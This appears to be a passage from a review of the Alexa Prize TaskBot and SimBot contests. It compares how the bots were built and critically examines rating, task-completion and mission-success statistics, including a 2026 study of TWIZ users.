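Arena also made moving around much easier than in TEACh. *BEAST*, by Chakraborty, Sidhu and colleagues, describes the bot built by Kingfisher, the University of Illinois team, and explains how much depends on Arena's built-in "go to" function. The model marks an object's pixels, called a mask, and Arena moves the robot to that object. In TEACh, the model has to choose every step and turn.

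With navigation already handled, Kingfisher could treat most of the problem as translating English into a short list of commands. When asked to put a donut in the break-room fridge and come back, its model produced commands to pick up the donut, go to the room and then the fridge, open it, place the donut inside, close the door and return. The model took no images as input, so the team could train it on about 30,000 instructions generated from templates. On a separate set of generated instructions, it got the whole sequence right 86.3% of the time, but only 49.8% of the time when an instruction joined two commands with "and".

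A higher success rate in Arena therefore doesn't show progress on TEACh. A TEACh session took the human Follower 132 actions on average, while the better of Amazon's two Arena baselines averaged about nine per mission. Results from JARVIS give some idea of how much movement matters. When Zheng and colleagues let the robot teleport to its targets, success in unseen rooms rose only from 15.8% to 18.8% on EDH, but from 1.8% to 10.2% on Trajectory from Dialogue, which has much longer tasks.

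### Arena's dataset and offline benchmark

Amazon also collected training data for Arena differently from TEACh. A planning program with full knowledge of the game generated the robot's actions for 3,044 tasks. Online workers watched videos of these actions and wrote instructions that would have led the robot to perform them. Annotators also added questions the robot might have asked, with answers. The resulting dataset had more than 9,000 sessions with 46,000 instructions.

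This avoids the aimless human actions that Min and colleagues criticised. But the conversations are less realistic than TEACh's, because the workers wrote them afterwards, and the same worker wrote each question and its answer.

The offline benchmark measures how many of 1,149 held-out sessions a model completes from the written instructions. Adding clarifying questions and their answers raised the completion rate of Amazon's better baseline, a neural network that combines vision and language, from 27.0% to 33.9%. However, the model was given the answers without having to work out what to ask.

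### Separate modules or a single model

SEAGULL, which won the live contest, and EMMA, another finalist, took opposite approaches. *SEAGULL* (2023) describes a system of separate modules. One converts the user's request into logical symbols. Another identifies objects, their condition and their relative positions. A state tracker combines this information into a record of the room, the user's wishes and task progress, and a central policy determines whether the bot moves, plans or talks.

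SEAGULL's vision also worked in layers. According to Shi and colleagues, one network found broad types of object, a second identified the exact type and condition, and hand-written rules checked the spatial relations. Like DANLI, SEAGULL used a planner to choose the robot's actions. A modular system like this is easier to repair because a team can see whether a mistake came from the language, the vision or the plan. However, an early mistake can disrupt every later step.

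EMMA used one model for all these jobs. *Multitask Multimodal Prompted Training for Interactive Embodied Task Completion* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model takes images and language as input and produces text, which can be a description of a picture or the robot's next action. Training on one job could then help with another. *Demonstrating EMMA* (Suglia, Hemanthage and colleagues) presents an earlier version, which used the same idea for household tasks.

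Pantazopoulos and colleagues report a 36.81% success rate for EMMA on Arena's offline benchmark, about three points above Amazon's best baseline. Gao and colleagues give EMMA a lower figure in their comparison of the finalists. The table combines their scores with Kingfisher's.

| Bot | How it chose actions | Offline success |
|---|---|---|
| GauchoAI | Rules and a neural model, with a filter for implausible actions | 36.5% |
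| SEAGULL | Rules to identify the request, then a planner | 31.0% |
| EMMA | One model that writes actions as text | 30.6% (36.8% in the team's paper) |
| Kingfisher | Text-only neural model, with vision added afterwards | 22.4% |
| ScottyBot | Neural language module, with maps for finding objects | 8.4% |
| SlugJARVIS | Rules for most requests and a language model for the rest | 3.7% |

The scores do not show which approach is better. GauchoAI's modular system did about as well as the best version of EMMA, while two other modular bots did very badly. SlugJARVIS came last in this offline test despite finishing third in the live contest. The test also allowed no conversation, so Kingfisher had to run without its clarifying questions.

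### Ambiguous words and missing objects

A SimBot that understood "pick up the mug" still had to choose the right one if there were three mugs on the table. Amazon's other Arena baseline was a version of the Episodic Transformer. Without the questions and answers, it predicted every action and type of object correctly in 71.3% of missions when it was given the correct view at each step. Its actual success rate was 18.4%. Some of the difference comes from errors that build up during a mission, but Gao and colleagues also found that the model could choose the wrong object of the right type.

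Kingfisher's bot chose the largest matching object in the image, assuming it was the closest. If the user asked for the red computer, the bot counted the red, green and blue pixels in each candidate. For "turn it on", the bot searched its past actions for the last object that it could turn on, so "it" could mean the time machine but not a mug. EMMA had a separate step that first judged whether a description was ambiguous and passed the result to the part that located the object. Arena also let a robot highlight an object on the screen to check that it had the right one.

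Even when a model chose the right object, Arena could act on the wrong one, because it selected whichever object overlapped most closely with the mask, the area the model had marked. Chakraborty and colleagues found that if a model marked a whole countertop, including an apple lying on it, Arena might select the apple.

To find objects out of view, several teams stored what the robot had seen in each room and used this to estimate where an object was likely to be. If Kingfisher's robot had already used the object, it went back to where it had seen it. Otherwise, it asked the user for permission to search. It then visited a fixed set of viewpoints in the room, starting with the nearest, and periodically said that it was still looking. If it didn't find the object, it asked the user for help.

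## How well did the bots work for the people who used them?

Public ratings rose during all three contests, but only 16% of users in the first TaskBot contest said they had finished a task, and the SimBots completed about half of their missions. These figures are hard to interpret because many people were only trying out a new Alexa feature and had nothing they needed to cook or repair, and most TaskBot users left without giving a rating.

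### What Amazon measured

Amazon's main measure was a user rating from 1 to 5, but the two contests used different questions. Alexa asked TaskBot users "How helpful was this TaskBot in assisting you?" and SimBot users "How would you rate your interaction with the robot?" People can enjoy a game without getting much help from the robot, so a SimBot rated 3.9 was not necessarily better than a TaskBot rated 3.3. For this reason, Shi and colleagues warn against comparing ratings across the contests.

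Gottardi and colleagues calculated the task completion rate from users' answers when Alexa asked whether they had completed their task:

task completion rate = "yes" answers ÷ (all sessions − sessions that resumed an earlier task)

The sessions being counted include those of people who never chose a task, and nobody checked whether a "yes" was true. SimBot had a firmer measure, based on the software's own checks:

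mission success rate = missions completed ÷ missions played

Even this score depends on both the robot and the user, since a patient player could help a weak robot succeed by giving it one simple command at a time.

### More browsing than cooking

In the first TaskBot contest, the finalists' rolling seven-day average rating rose from 2.7 to 3.23 in 24 weeks. The cumulative average for all ten teams rose from 2.8 to 3.23. Amazon chose the finalists partly on their ratings, so their trend probably looks a little better than a typical team's.

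The average session had 5.47 turns of searching for a task and 2.39 turns of carrying out its steps. For cooking tasks, the average for carrying out steps was 1.53 turns. Users who said they had finished a recipe spent only 4.70 turns on its steps, which is fewer than the number of steps in most recipes. Gottardi and colleagues suspect that many of them were reading the recipe rather than cooking. The 16% completion rate may therefore overstate how much cooking people did, but it may also understate how often the bots helped people who wanted to cook, because it counts everyone who was only browsing as a failure. Just over 10% of users came back to a task they had left unfinished.

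Chen and colleagues found that TacoBot's ratings in the semifinals depended on where the conversation ended. Users who stopped while searching gave an average rating of 3.31, those who stopped partway through a task gave 3.71, and those who completed one gave 4.27. The remaining 19% of rated conversations ended outside these stages, mostly after a serious problem such as an empty search result or a request the bot had to refuse, and averaged 2.88. The paper's percentages are consistent with a total of 254 conversations, which would mean that the 4.27 average is based on only about 51 ratings.

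### Advertising and the second contest

Agichtein and colleagues report that the finalists' average rating rose from below 3.0 to above 3.3 during the second contest. Amazon also changed who was using the bots during those months by advertising them on the home screens of Alexa devices, starting shortly before the semifinals. Daily traffic reached about 1,000 times its level at the same stage of the first contest. Fischer and colleagues report that GRILLBot had hundreds of thousands of users over the two contests.

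The extra traffic let teams try riskier ideas, because Amazon left the ratings from some sessions out of the leaderboard. It also brought in many people who were only exploring. The average session lasted just under five minutes, too short to cook most meals. Amazon advises against comparing the two years' ratings because of these users and because the advertising favoured devices with screens.

During the semifinals, Amazon also added rating buttons to the screen, and the share of conversations longer than 30 seconds that received a rating rose from 30% to 40%. Some of the change in the average could therefore come from a change in who was rating. The paper also gives a "maximum" rating, the best single-day rating of any finalist in a seven-day period, which settled at around 4.0. The average is the better guide because a team can have a lucky day.

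To reduce some of these problems, Amazon compared pairs of bots using only people who had rated both. If someone had rated a bot more than once, Amazon took the average of that person's ratings. It then counted how many people preferred each bot and calculated how likely such a split would be if every preference were a coin toss. Suppose 20 people preferred one bot to the other, and 15 of them chose bot A. The probability of at least 15 choosing A by chance is

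[C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.02

where C(20,15) is the number of ways to pick 15 people out of 20. This method, called a sign test, removes the problem that one person's 3 may be another's 4. However, it ignores how strong a preference is, and it covers only people who came back, who probably liked TaskBots more than most. Agichtein and colleagues used the test in evaluating the bots but published no results from it.

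The live final, in which people made guacamole and origami, was a better test of practical help. Agichtein and colleagues found these conversations far deeper and harder for the bots than those in which people only talked about a task. But two tasks are a small sample, and the paper gives no scores for them.

Amazon reported a large improvement from a single feature, which it tested on its internal TaskBot. When a user made a vague request like "dinner recipes", the bot now asked about preferences, such as cuisine. Its average rating rose from 3.16 in the week before the change (18–25 April 2023) to 3.78 in the week after (27 April–4 May).

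Amazon made no other changes to the bot in that time, but it did not assign users at random to the old and new versions, so the users may have differed between the two weeks. The second week ran into May, when the university bots opened to the public. The paper also does not give the number of ratings. If the ratings varied as much as TWIZ's did in the first contest, about 50 a week would be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but a change in users could still explain the difference.

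A better method is an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users over the same period. TWIZ's team ran one on the bot's fun facts during the first contest, with over 1,000 conversations. Ferreira and colleagues write in their 2023 contest report that the facts increased engagement and could also raise the average rating.

### What 30,000 conversations with TWIZ show

In September 2026, three years after the contests ended, TWIZ's developers, Ferreira and colleagues, published the most detailed account of TaskBot users. They studied 12 months of conversations with the version that won the second contest. They removed conversations with fewer than three turns, and those in which more than 10% of the turns were unrelated to the bot's job, such as requests for music. This left 30,000 conversations, of which users had rated over 5,000. About 56% of users selected a task,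 and those who started one got through half of its steps on average.

| Rated conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|
| All | 3.44 |
| User never started a task | 3.05 |
| User started a task | 3.84 |
| User completed a task | 4.17 |

The study cannot show whether finishing a task makes people happier with the bot. People who already like the bot are also more likely to keep going, and someone with a real meal to cook has more reason to finish than someone who is exploring.

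The differences between the groups are large, but any one user's rating is very hard to predict. The team compared 39 features of the conversations with the ratings using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The highest correlation was 0.26, for how far the user got through the task, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ranked ratings. Ratings clustered around 1 and 5, so every group contained both delighted and very dissatisfied users.

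People who read the conversations afterwards often disagreed with the users' ratings. Three annotators rated 100 transcripts, 20 for each score users gave. With ratings grouped as negative (1–2) or positive (3–5), the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The annotators seem to have been only about 0.3 points stricter than users on the same conversations. They gave an average score of 2.7, while the users' average was 3.0 because the sample had 20 conversations at each user score. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the disagreement to strictness, but they compare the 2.7 with a user average of 3.4, which apparently comes from the full set of ratings. Strictness therefore explains less of the disagreement than the paper suggests. A transcript also leaves out things the user knew, such as whether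 the dish turned out well.

Two teams had already tried to predict ratings during the contests. *Rating Prediction in Conversational Task Assistants with Behavioral and Conversational-Flow Features* (Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães, 2023) used 1,681 rated conversations from TWIZ's first contest, when only about 10% of users left a rating. The best model could tell a high rating (4 or 5) from a lower one 69.6% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing "high". In 12 of the 50 errors the team examined, the model was hard to fault because the bot had answered every request correctly and the user still gave a low rating.

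In the other attempt, *DiWBot* (Magnotti, George and colleagues, 2023), a Rutgers University team read 160 rated conversations and found that roughly 20% of the ratings did not fit what had happened. Some people gave one or two stars when nothing seemed to have gone wrong, and others gave four or five after the bot had failed. The team also trained a model to predict ratings, using 427 of them, but its typical error was 2.39 points. Always guessing 3 would have done better, since that guess is never more than 2 points off, so the poor result reflects the model more than the users.

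The 2026 study also compared TWIZ's users with the paid workers who had created the Wizard of Tasks training dialogues.

| | TWIZ users | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a message | 2.9 words | 12.8 words |
| Complex actions, such as questions and substitutions | 8.8% | 47.5% |
| Unclear, off-topic or sensitive requests | About 17% | Almost none |

Most real users moved through a task in order and asked for little besides the next step. They usually gave up after the bot failed to understand them once or twice. A team that built its bot around the paid workers' conversations would therefore have put much of its effort into questions users seldom asked, and too little into handling misunderstandings.

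Even the TWIZ figures leave out many of the people who used the bot. In the 2023 contest report, unrated conversations averaged 2.35 turns and rated ones 7.46, so the typical unrated conversation was too short to be included in the 2026 study. The filter also removed the sessions with the most off-topic requests, so the true share of such requests was probably higher than 17%. The study does not report how many conversations it removed.

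Of the conversations that remained, five in six had no rating. If all of those had been rated 1, the average would have been 1.4 instead of 3.44. If all had been rated 5, it would have been 4.7. Neither extreme is plausible, but the ratings alone cannot show where in that range the true average lies. The study is good evidence of what people did once they engaged with TWIZ, but much weaker evidence of how satisfied its users were overall.

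### SimBot ratings and missions

The SimBot finalists' seven-day average rating rose from 3.0 to 3.9 over 22 weeks. The running average for all ten teams rose only from 3.6 to 3.7, partly because it included every rating since the start and so changed slowly. Amazon began reporting mission success rates in week 13. Over the next eight weeks, the finalists' rate rose from 49% to 52%, and the running average for all teams rose from 41% to 49%.

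The finalists' ratings therefore improved far more than their mission success, but the two were measured over different periods. Mission success may have risen faster in the first 12 weeks, for which Shi and colleagues give no figures. The teams also worked on features that could please users without raising mission success, such as livelier replies and suggestions about what to do next.

The public's favourite was not the winner. According to UC Santa Barbara, GauchoAI, the eventual runner-up, ranked first in the user-feedback stage.

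### Did the SimBots cope with new missions?

A useful robot has to handle tasks its developers did not prepare it for. Amazon tested this in week 17 by adding five missions with new objects and actions. Teams could not change their bots while users played these missions. Amazon reported its baseline's results for comparison.

| | Familiar missions | New missions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalists | 53% | 55% | +2 points |
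| All ten teams | 45% | 47% | +2 points |
| Amazon's baseline | 45% | 55% | +10 points |

On the new missions, the finalists lost their eight-point lead over the baseline and the average team did worse than the baseline, although Shi and colleagues conclude that the teams found approaches that generalised to unseen objects and tasks. Performance did not collapse, but if all the teams played a similar number of missions, the five that missed the final succeeded only about 39% of the time on the new ones, 16 points below the model they had started from.

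The simplest explanation is that the new missions were easier. If so, the teams should have gained about as much as the baseline, which gained 10 points. They gained 2 points, which suggests that some of their improvements worked only on the missions they had practised. Teams had been able to replay those missions, read users' comments and adjust their bots to fit.

Chance could also explain the result. If users played 100 familiar and 100 new missions with the baseline, the margin of error on the change would be about 14 points, more than the change itself. With 1,000 of each, it would be about 4 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Shi and colleagues do not report how many missions users played, so it is unclear how likely chance is to explain the result.

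The paper also does not report individual teams' results, any measure of the missions' difficulty, or whether Alexa assigned users to the baseline in the same way as to the other bots. Nikandrou, a member of EMMA's team, writes in *Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge* that the bot generalised strongly to unseen missions, but nobody can check such claims without the team results. Nikandrou adds that EMMA sometimes struggled when users stated an overall goal instead of giving concrete instructions, so success on a new mission could depend on how users explained it.

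The table suggests that the bots could complete about half of a small set of new missions with a person's help. It does not show that the teams' work made them better at this than Amazon's baseline.

### Why team averages agree when individual ratings do not

During the SimBot semifinals, the ten teams' average ratings and mission success rates had a Pearson correlation, a measure of how closely points follow a straight line, of 0.92. In the TWIZ study, nothing about a conversation had a correlation above 0.26 with its rating. The contests were different, but both results could easily be true of the same bot, since the first compares team averages and the second compares individual conversations.

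One player might give a 1 because of a speech recognition error, and another might give a 5 because the robot was funny. Averaging the ratings over thousands of games cancels out most of these individual differences and leaves the difference between the teams.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that success adds 0.7 points to a player's rating on average, that half of all missions succeed, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 1.55, as in TWIZ's first contest. The correlation across individual games is then

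0.7 × 0.5 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 0.23

where 0.5 is the standard deviation of an outcome that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Now suppose there are ten teams with 3,000 games each, and that their success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Success then produces a spread of 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 points in the teams' average ratings. Everything else that affects ratings adds a spread of only about 0.03, because it mostly averages out. The correlation across the teams is about

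0.07 ÷ √(0.07² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.92

Both figures come from the same players and games. A high correlation between team averages means that mission success is a good guide to which teams users will prefer, but it doesn't show that a satisfied player's robot probably completed the mission.

The correlation of 0.92 is also imprecise because it is based on only ten teams, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.98. It does not show that completing missions caused the higher ratings, since a team with a faster and more reliable bot would probably do better on both measures.
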